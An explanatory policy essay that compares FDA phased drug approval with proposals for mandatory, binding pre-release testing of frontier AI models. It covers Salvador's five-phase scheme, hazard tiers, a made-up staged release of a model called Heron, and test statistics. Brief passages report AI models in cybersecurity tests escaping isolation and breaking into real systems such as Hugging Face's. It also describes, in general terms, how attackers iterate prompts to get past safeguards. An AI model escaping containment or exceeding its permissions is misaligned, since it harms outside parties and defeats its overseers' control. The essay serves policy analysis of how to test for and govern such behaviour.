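# Drug-Style Phased Testing for Frontier AI Models: Can Mandatory Pre-Release Tests Be Made Binding?

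## How does drug approval work, and what makes it binding?

Drug-style phased testing for AI is a proposal to require the most capable AI models to go through a set sequence of safety tests before release, and to give a regulator the power to refuse release after seeing the results. It borrows from drug approval in the United States, where a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it based on trials the company must run. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites seven proposals for FDA-style licensing of AI, including one from Microsoft.

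The proposals cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models usually cost more to develop than others, have abilities that people can use for harm as well as good, and pose risks to society at large. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and its safeguards before outside users can access it. Testing can prevent harm only if somebody has the power to act on a bad result, and American drug law is a detailed, long-running example of how a government can give itself that power.

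### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and, usually, in animals. Biotility's *drug development overview*, a University of Florida summary, explains that these preclinical studies tend to be small but must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Before testing the drug in people, the company must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the toxicity results, manufacturing details, the plan for each proposed study and any data from earlier human use.

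A review team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist then has 30 days to examine the application, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research. A local ethics board must also review the study. If the team finds that the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, or that the application gives too little information about the dangers, it can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. Holds are rare. More often the FDA sends comments and lets the trial go ahead, and it leaves companies wide latitude over the design. But the FDA can still stop a trial after it begins, because the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, the statute behind the system, allows a hold "at any time", provided the agency gives its reasons in writing.

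Human trials then come in phases. They generally follow one another, although the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* section allows them to overlap. The FDA gives these figures:

| Phase | Purpose | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find how much of the drug the body tolerates, its acute side effects and how it acts in the body | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
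| Phase 2 | Gather more safety data and early evidence of efficacy; work out how to design Phase 3 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Show whether the drug benefits a specific population; find rarer and longer-term side effects | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |
| Phase 4 | Monitor safety after approval | Several thousand patients | – | – |

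Multiplying these shares together shows that, of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3, and six or seven get past it. About 93 therefore drop out, 77 of them before any large trial begins, while few people are taking the drug.

Enrolling more people in each phase also makes rarer side effects easier to detect. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* people who take the drug is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 people and 95% for 3,000. If the side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, the chance among 3,000 people is only about 26%. Phase 3 therefore supplies most of the safety data but cannot supply all of it, and the FDA often orders further studies after a drug goes on sale.

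After finishing its trials, the company files a New Drug Application. The U.S. Code requires full reports of the investigations into safety and effectiveness, the drug's composition, a description of how it is manufactured and the proposed label. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The statute gives the agency 180 days from filing to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agree to a longer period. Inspectors visit the factory. The company then receives either an approval or a complete response letter, which turns the application down in its present form. The agency's guide calls for adequate data from two large controlled trials, though since 1997 the law has let the FDA accept one such trial if other evidence confirms it.

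If new evidence shows that an approved drug is unsafe, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, on whose behalf the FDA acts, must withdraw the approval after offering the company a hearing. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937, no US law required a company to test a drug before selling it. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt only with adulteration and false labels. That year the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial medicine that patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. The company's chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked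 the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. Many of the patients it killed were children with sore throats, and a medical history article, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, puts the number of deaths at 105.

The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the product only because the name "Elixir Sulfanilamide" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", there would have been no violation.

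Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. Manufacturers now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, lists factory inspections and court injunctions among the agency's other new powers. It also describes the 1938 law as requiring pre-market approval, which slightly overstates the requirement. According to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, an application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government had postponed that date in writing, and a postponement could not run past the 180th day. A company could therefore sell its drug if the FDA took no action.

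The 1938 Act also dealt only with safety. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) describes how the FDA told the maker of a drug called Lutrexin that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify the claims of effectiveness. The FDA still let the application take effect, because the law gave it no ground for objecting.

Thalidomide exposed the other weaknesses. A German firm introduced the sedative in 1956, and companies later sold it in more than 40 countries, partly as a remedy for morning sickness. In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell it in the United States and assigned it to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency only weeks before. John Swann, the agency's historian, tells the story in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Kelsey thought the evidence was closer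 to testimonials than to clinical research and returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. The company appealed to her superior, who backed her. In early 1961 she read in a British medical journal that the drug seemed to cause nerve damage, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy, which the company never provided. Late that year two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, independently traced clusters of severe limb defects in newborns to thalidomide. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide.

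The approval requirement kept thalidomide off the US market but did not prevent all American injuries. While the application was pending, the company had been giving the drug to doctors as an experimental treatment. The FDA assumed this was a typical investigation with a few dozen clinicians, but the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) reports that 1,200 physicians had received the drug. Swann puts the number of patients at 15,000 to 20,000, more than 600 of them pregnant. Of the 17 American births with thalidomide injuries, about ten resulted from this supposed trial and the rest from pills that parents had brought in from abroad.

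Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, which had grown out of hearings on prices and was struggling for support. His staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post* in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the amendments on October 10. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. The FDA gained closer control over trials, whose subjects had to give informed consent, and Congress told it to review the drugs it had allowed since 1938 on safety alone. The old law had forbidden the sale of a new drug unless an application was in effect, but applications could take effect automatically. Congress removed that provision and inserted the words "an approval of" before "an application", so companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

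### A test joined to a veto

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied drug regulators for two decades, calls this kind of arrangement approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before some further activity, such as releasing a product, and uses the data from those tests to decide whether all or part of that activity may go ahead. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), published some months earlier, had a slightly narrower definition, in which the decision concerned only the marketing of a product. The wider definition fits the drug system better, since a clinical hold blocks research rather than sales. It also allows for an AI regulator to step in well before a model is released to the public.

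The two halves of the definition, required experiments and permission before sale, can exist separately, but each strengthens the other. Many governments make a business fill in a form or pay a fee before it may trade, without requiring any experiment. The FDA inspects food factories but does not approve most foods before sale. When one agency holds both powers, companies have reason to follow its views on how to run a proper trial, because ignoring them risks a refusal. The regulator will probably also want more evidence than the company would have wanted for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the system's cost comes from the experiments, and comparatively little from the final decision.

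The FDA can block a new drug because the statute bans anyone from putting one into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. Selling without approval is itself an offence, so the FDA does not have to prove that the drug harmed anyone, or look for a mistake on the label as it did in 1937.

The burden of proof falls heavily on the company. The government must refuse an application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, but also if they "do not show" that it is safe, if the company left out a reasonably applicable kind of test, or if there is too little information to decide. The company can challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court, but the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the refusal normally stays in force during the case.

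Companies need the FDA's permission to start a trial, so the agency also knows which trials are happening. Carpenter and Ezell emphasize this. The regulator follows the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail, and the final application must contain full reports. A company would therefore find it hard to run a disappointing trial in secret and submit only the favorable ones. Thalidomide shows how much can go wrong when the regulator has only a vague idea of what a company is doing in the name of research.

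The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* section makes it an offence to market a drug in breach of the approval rule. The *Penalties* section sets a maximum of one year in prison, or three for a repeat offence or for intent to defraud or mislead. The basic offence requires no such intent. The government can also seize the goods. A court may let the owner of an adulterated product bring it into compliance and take it back, but if a court condemns a drug for lack of approval, the U.S. Code requires that it be destroyed.

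For a large drug company, the risk to its next application may be a stronger deterrent than the threat of prison. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so even a thriving firm depends on future approvals from the same agency. Carpenter argues that this dependence gives the firm a strong reason to behave well toward the agency. The incentive comes from the market for medicines rather than the statute, so copying the statute into another industry would not necessarily reproduce it.

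### Failing the test, and missing the deadline

People who call for "mandatory testing" of AI can mean either a duty to be tested or a duty to pass. Under a duty to be tested, a company must submit its product for testing and perhaps hand over the results. A duty to pass also forbids release if the results are bad. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government. Carpenter and Ezell, who doubt that frontier AI fits the drug pattern neatly, use the order as an example of a testing rule with no approval attached. The government would have learned of an alarming result, but the reporting rule gave it no power to stop the release. The drug regulator was in much the same position on effectiveness before 1962, when it read the studies of Lutrexin, found them inadequate and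 still had to let the drug through.

The FDA decides whether to approve a drug by weighing its benefits against its risks for the uses and conditions on the proposed label, not by applying a fixed passing score. Side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a treatment for a deadly cancer. A requirement to pass therefore needs both a test and someone with the authority to decide what counts as good enough.

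It also needs a default outcome, which determines whether a company may release its product if the regulator misses the deadline. Under the 1938 Act, the company could. Kelsey had 60 days to find a reason to send the thalidomide application back, and a slower or more timid officer could have let the drug onto the market without ever approving it. Since 1962 the FDA has had 180 days to decide, but if it misses that deadline, the company still cannot legally sell the drug, and patients who might have benefited have to wait. An AI law that required testing but allowed release when an overstretched agency ran out of time would have the same default as the 1938 Act.

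The same statute sets the opposite default for trials. A company that has submitted its plans may begin testing on people after 30 days unless the FDA objects. This default carries far less risk than it would for drug approval, because a first trial involves a few dozen closely monitored volunteers and the FDA can still halt it after it starts.

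## What would drug-style phases look like for an AI model?

People who ask for an "FDA for AI" usually want a regulator that can block a model's release. Few of their proposals describe an equivalent to the phases of drug testing, in which more people take a drug as the evidence about it improves.

### Where the idea came from

The comparison with drug regulation is older than ChatGPT. "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt in the *Administrative Law Review*, called for a federal agency to review dangerous algorithms before they reached the market. Two years later Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the AI researcher Stuart Russell published "AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials" in *Wired*.

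Gary Marcus brought the idea to a Senate hearing in May 2023, where he testified alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman told the Senate that his company supported licensing with "pre-deployment risk assessments", according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024). But a licence can cover a company rather than a product. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licence that would require developers to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. Under that wording, a developer with a good testing programme could keep its licence even if one of its models did badly on the tests. The senators' later bill would make developers take part in a federal evaluation programme before using a model commercially, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to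 market* (2025).

In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published "Safe before sale", in which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew lessons for AI from the FDA's methods. Salvador calls it the most intensive earlier treatment of the subject, but notes that it has no detailed model of an approval system. *Certified Safe*, published in August 2024, was an attempt to supply one.

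The idea returned in 2026 with more powerful backers. In May, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said models should be proven safe "just like an FDA drug". According to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House was then considering an executive order that would require approval before deployment. It had not disclosed what controls it would impose on a model after a bad test result.

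Third Way, a Washington think tank, published a fuller proposal in August. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that every frontier model should undergo a mandatory review and that the law should forbid releasing any that fails. Reviewers would have to decide whether the model is safe to release, and evaluation would run throughout development and continue after launch. Sexton wants their decisions to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. He does not set out a sequence of tests or say what result would count as a failure. He treats the FDA partly as a warning, because it can take years to act while companies release new models within months.

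On October 6, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a podcast that AI companies should face at least the same requirement as drug companies, which have to convince the FDA that their products are safe. He said this takes drug companies a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars. *Hinton proposes FDA-style approval for AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, does not mention him suggesting phases.

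Hassett and Hinton take the name and the veto from drug regulation. Sexton adds an early step, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model before everyone else, but does not set out a full sequence of phases. Only Salvador describes phases in enough detail to show how they would work, and they resemble aircraft certification more than drug trials.

### Salvador's five phases

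Salvador takes most of the scheme from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies each new type of aircraft. Salvador imagines a new regulator, the Federal AI Administration, inside the Department of Energy. A model would go through five phases, and the company would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next. A slow agency would therefore hold up the company, as a slow FDA has held up drug companies since 1962.

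In the first phase, Ideation, the company is still deciding what to build. It consults the agency informally and then reports how much computing power it plans to use for training. A plan above 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, triggers the full process. Salvador took this threshold from President Biden's executive order, and no model had crossed it by mid-2024. Computing power is easy to measure, and the threshold spares the agency from reviewing small projects.

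But developers keep getting more out of smaller models. Mistral-7B, from late 2023, had one-fortieth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) as the best model of 2021, yet beat it on a standard multiple-choice test. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ could miss a larger number of dangerous models each year. Salvador would let the agency regulate smaller models with unusual designs, but the agency can do so only if it knows about them.

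In the second phase, Before Training, the company would apply for permission to train. For most projects, the agency would set up a board of independent machine-learning experts and its own senior inspectors to rule on this application and every later one. The company would have to submit the model's design and training data, a schedule, its safety measures and evidence that its data centres can resist theft. Theft is a major reason for starting so early, because a trained model is effectively a single file, and anyone who copies it gets what the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

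The company must also predict how well the model will perform at several checkpoints during training, with a margin of error for each. This is probably the cleverest part of the scheme, because it gives the company good reason to be accurate. If it predicts too high, it has to pay for security it does not need, and if it predicts too low, it risks a halt partway through training.

Training is the third phase and usually lasts several months. The company tests the model at each checkpoint, and inspectors verify that the company is following its plan. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the company must revise its forecasts, and tighten security if the new forecasts point to a much more capable model. The board can pause training in extreme cases. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is expected to improve a great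 deal more.

Meanwhile the agency and the company agree on what the company will have to prove about the finished model. The agency leads on the "certification basis", a list of requirements, and the company leads on a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them. Aviation rules can be very exact. Emergency lights must provide enough light for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger plane, had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. Salvador wants the requirements for AI to be just as testable but offers no list, saying that a sufficient one would probably be longer than *Certified Safe*.

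A long list also requires very reliable tests. Suppose a model meets 32 requirements, and each test correctly passes it 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model has a 0.98³², or about 52%, chance of passing all 32 tests. The agency could let companies repeat a failed test, but every repeat also gives an unsafe model another chance to pass.

In the fourth phase, Compliance Showing and Finding, the company runs the agreed experiments, using techniques that draw out the worst the model can do. The agency, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones, and can add its own private tests. If the board cannot confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more evidence or rule that the model falls short. The company may then alter the model, which means repeating a large share of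 the tests, or propose a narrower release to which the requirement does not apply, such as one limited to vetted customers.

A company that satisfies the board receives a "model deployment card" listing the conditions under which it may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. In the last phase, Post-Deployment, the company reports incidents and works with the agency to retest the model as people find new ways to extend its capabilities. Inspectors continue to visit, and the agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate.

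This would give the regulator a veto before the product exists. The FDA has no such power, since a drug company can make any molecule and test it in a dish without the FDA's approval. But Salvador's phases follow the stages of building the model. Unless the deployment card requires a slower release, the public gets access all at once at the end, with no equivalent of a drug trial's expansion from 50 volunteers to 3,000 patients.

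### Tiers of access and tiers of danger

Sexton calls for "tiered" release, meaning that some users should get a model before others. Other people use "tiered" for a scale of danger, with stricter requirements for more hazardous models. An AI law could use both. Phases would determine how many people may use a model while the evidence is still coming in, and a hazard scale would determine how much protection the model needs. A model's hazard level might never change.

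*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The US standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define the levels and safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

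The paper's two precedents are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The nuclear categories depend on whether an accident could have effects beyond the site, across the site or only close to the accident. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for deadly ones that often have no vaccine or treatment. An inspector can usually work out the category or level from what is in the building, but examiners have to discover a new AI model's level by testing it. They will set the level too low if their tests fail to bring out everything the model can do.

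The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which seems optimistic. In June comments on a blueprint for federal legislation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the methods for evaluating severe risks and a supply of certified assessors do not yet exist. It expected the work to take several years.

Under the November framework, federal examiners would also work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check that the safeguards fit the hazard. But the paper includes no rule requiring a company to get permission before it releases a model, so the company could still choose the launch date.

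AI companies already have their own scales. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and finds that they share the idea of a capability threshold, the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new protections. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes two recent results. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to the third level of its scale, because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. The company judged that the model did not reach the next threshold, which concerns experts and novel weapons. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not the critical level, and added precautions anyway.

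Nobody can tell from these results which of the two models is more dangerous, because each company set its own thresholds. Each company also decides how much remaining risk to accept, a step that Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls "Risk Acceptance Determination".

Companies can change their scales as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company was adding costly monitoring at the time, so the new rules may well be stricter. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it.

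China has a common scale, but it grades uses of AI rather than models. TC260, a national standards committee, adopted five tiers of risk in 2025, and according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), an application that designs pathogens would count as a "major" or "especially major" risk. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) retains a set of grading principles. A scale for uses works well for a product with one purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know in advance everything people will use it for.

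### An invented example

The following illustration combines the two kinds of tier. The model and all the numbers are made up.

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Early tests put it at a high hazard level, so it has to go through every stage. A model at the lowest level might go straight from the laboratory to the public. The company and the regulator agree on the stopping rules before the tests begin, and Heron can move to the next stage only when the regulator approves.

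| Gate | Question | Evidence | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained laboratory tests → 50 selected partners | How dangerous is Heron without its safeguards, and can the company keep control of it? | Government examiners' tests of hacking and weapons knowledge on isolated machines; attempts to steal the model | Heron gets out of the test environment, or examiners manage to copy it |
| Selected partners → 100,000 verified users | Have defenders had time to use it, and does it keep to its permissions in real work? | 90 days of partners' logs; a list of the flaws they found and repaired | Partners have repaired fewer than 90% of the critical flaws, or Heron has taken a serious unauthorised action |
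| Verified users → general release | Do the safeguards hold against strangers? | 60 days of wider use; 3,000 attempts by paid testers to get help with a serious attack | Any attempt succeeds |
| After general release | Has testing missed anything? | Incident reports; repeat tests with new techniques | The company cannot close a way round the safeguards within three days; Heron goes back to verified users |

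The first phase has to include a test of the laboratory's own containment, because testing a model can harm outsiders, while a Phase 1 drug trial normally puts only its volunteers at risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

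The company's staff might also start using Heron before it reaches any gate. In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition asks for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. A regulator could meet that request by treating everyday staff use as a release.

The partner stage gives defenders a head start. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have the same tools. Because the partners need a model that is very good at hacking, that skill does not by itself keep Heron in the laboratory. But the partners are competent and well-meaning, so the regulator learns little from their experience about what a criminal would do with the model. Evidence of that has to come later, from the limited public stage and from people it pays to behave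 like criminals.

If 3,000 attempts in a row fail, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. The arithmetic is the same as for rare side effects in a Phase 3 trial. If people made a million similar attempts after general release, as many as 1,000 could work, and the regulator would have to decide beforehand whether that was tolerable. The estimate assumes that later attackers are no better than the testers, but one person who finds a reliable method can post it online and sharply raise everyone's success rate.

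If the model failed at a gate, the company could fix the safeguards and try again, or permanently limit Heron to verified users, who may have the most use for it.

The last row works only if the company runs Heron on its own computers and can withdraw access. If it published the model as open weights, anyone could download a copy and nobody could get the copies back. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) includes the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in the present rules. In this example, publishing the weights would need another gate with a much higher standard of proof, because no later stopping rule could correct a mistake.

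### How Anthropic released Mythos and Fable

Anthropic took a similar route in 2026 but set the conditions for moving between stages itself. In April it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. It withheld the model from the public and shared it with 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", Fable's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

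The April step closely resembles Heron's first gate, and Anthropic deserves credit for taking it when no law required it to. But no regulator had to agree that the model was ready for partners in April or that its successor was ready for the public in June. Some outside evidence that a regulator would have wanted before any partner had access came only in June, when the research group Epoch AI published "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" This review of the public evidence found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

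The public also received a different model, Fable 5, from the one the partners had used, Mythos Preview. Two months of experience with Mythos Preview would have taught Anthropic something about Fable 5, but a drug company cannot test one compound on patients and then sell a closely related one based on those results. Under Salvador's rules, even additional training of the same model would require repeating a large sample of the tests.

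The government intervened between the two launches. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House objected when Anthropic planned to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos Preview. It cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government. The second reason does not concern the model's safety. Days after Fable's launch, another company found a way round its safeguards, and the government used export controls to suspend access. In the same week, Anthropic published a policy framework calling for the government to have authority to block risky models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026).

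A company can also choose to hold back its own model. By October OpenAI had held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions, Ifeng reports. But a company's competitors don't have to be as cautious. Early access to a model gives defenders a head start only until somebody else releases one that is equally good at hacking, and Sexton describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as similar in capability to Fable 5. No rule required the two companies to put their models through the same stages.

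## Where does the comparison with drugs break down?

Drug approval depends on facts about drugs and drug companies that an AI law could not simply copy. Carpenter and Ezell list them. The product is a molecule that a regulator can identify, and a manageable number of companies make such products. Scientists know how to measure most of the likely harms. Trials take place in hospitals, where outsiders can see them. A company would also struggle to market a secret drug, because insurers would not pay for it.

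In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell thought that frontier AI met few of these conditions. They did not rule out that approval could work, since policy and the industry could both change. The most serious obstacles, in their view, were enforcing the rules and the poor match between AI tests and "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which drug regulators work.

### Which model did the regulator approve?

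A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer can fine-tune an approved model by training it further on new examples, and a customer can connect it to software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter how dangerous the model is, although the second doesn't change the model itself. A company might also train a new model so similar to an old one that the law does not count it as new.

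Regulators would also learn less from monitoring AI models after release than they do from monitoring drugs. They can pool reports from thousands of patients because all the patients took the same molecule, but incident reports about a model that exists in hundreds of altered versions are much harder to combine.

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A regulator who tested only the finished product would learn little about how the same model behaves without those instructions and software.

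Drug law had to solve a milder version of this problem. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the law helped make drugs identifiable by creating categories such as the "investigational new drug". An AI law could define the approved product as a model together with its instructions, tools and permissions, and treat a change to any of them as a possible reason to retest.

Salvador proposes something close to this in *Certified Safe*. A developer that wanted to fine-tune an approved model to fix a safety problem would notify the agency. If the change was significant, the developer would also repeat a sample of the tests while the model stayed in use. If a serious fault appeared, the agency could order a recall, much as the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024 until they had been inspected.

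Retesting a model after each change would work fairly well for changes the developer makes, but less well for customers' changes, because customers usually know less about the model and have fewer resources for testing it. If the model stays in use during retesting, the public uses each update before the results are in.

### Harms without a track record

Drug reviewers know roughly which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have long measured how often drugs damage it and what happens to the patients. Cancer medicine has a subfield that studies how its drugs affect the heart. Reviewers can therefore estimate the probability and severity of most of the likely harms.

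Carpenter and Ezell question whether anyone can list the possible harms of a frontier AI model and estimate how likely each one is. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. A regulator might know that a model could help somebody attack a power grid, for example, but be unable to estimate the probability. John Kay and Mervyn King use "radical uncertainty" for a deeper problem, in which people cannot even complete the list. Testers mostly look for harms that somebody has already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

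This uncertainty weakens the assurance a passed test gives more than it weakens the case for letting a regulator block a release. American drug law makes the company bear the consequences of uncertainty, and an AI law could do the same. But the regulator might then refuse every model, since somebody can always imagine a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because an exercise produced a horrific scenario.

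Carpenter and Ezell's own answer is to learn through policy experiments. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and it improved along with pharmacology and statistics. In some fields, the FDA now approves most new drugs based on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as tumour growth, that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as survival. Researchers had to learn which measurements were reliable, and people still argue about some of them. Carpenter and Ezell hope that lighter AI rules, such as duties to register models and report incidents, could produce similar knowledge about AI, especially if different countries try different rules.

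Salvador is less patient, and in *Certified Safe* urgently calls for better evaluation techniques, a start on specifying what makes a model ready for release, and better tracking of computing power. Salvador also rates writing a complete list of safety requirements as a "deep" challenge, meaning approval cannot succeed without much more work on it.

Carpenter and Ezell admit that relying on regulators to learn gradually has a serious weakness. The FDA gained its powers after disasters that killed or injured many people but left the country able to respond. The worst AI disasters might leave it unable to respond, so regulators might need strict rules before they have the experience to write them well.

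### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Even a well-defined harm may be too rare for tests to find. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it in a certain way, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible when no test has failed, statisticians usually set this expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

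| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Drug regulators can accept the same limit in a Phase 3 trial of 3,000 patients partly because a rare side effect harms one patient at a time, and doctors may notice a pattern before many people have taken the drug. But a popular model could quickly reach a billion uses, and a single failure could hurt people who had never used it.

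AI developers have a large advantage over drug companies because running a test on a model is much cheaper than enrolling a patient in a trial. A developer could run a model three million times if software set up the tasks and marked the results, but a drug company could not realistically recruit that many volunteers.

Reviewing test results on a large scale is already possible. In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its records for cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the internet and entered real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had found all three incidents by the second day. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the six.

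Four of those six runs came from the same test scenario, and a single mistake in setting up the tests caused all six. Failures that share a cause tend to come in clusters, so the 3/*n* formula understates how high the failure rate could be. Suppose a company runs 30 scenarios 100 times each. If all the runs of a scenario tend to turn out the same way, the company learns little more from its 3,000 results than it would from 30 tests. Thirty tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in ten.

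Attackers cause a bigger problem because they choose inputs to make the model fail, whereas patients don't try to make a drug harm them. The formula applies when later uses are like random draws from the same pool as the tests. Suppose that one in a million phrasings of a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards, and does so every time. A set of 3,000 random phrasings would have only a 0.3% chance of including it. But an attacker can try a phrasing, look at the response and build on whatever came closest to working. After finding the right phrasing, the attacker succeeds on every attempt, although the average rate across all phrasings is still one in a million.

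Regulators could partly solve this problem by hiring skilled people to attack the model and measuring how much effort they need. If a good team took 400 hours to succeed, that would be more informative than thousands of failed attempts by a script, although a more talented team might need only four hours. In 2024 Salvador noted that researchers were publishing many effective new attacks every month, so any estimate would probably go out of date quickly.

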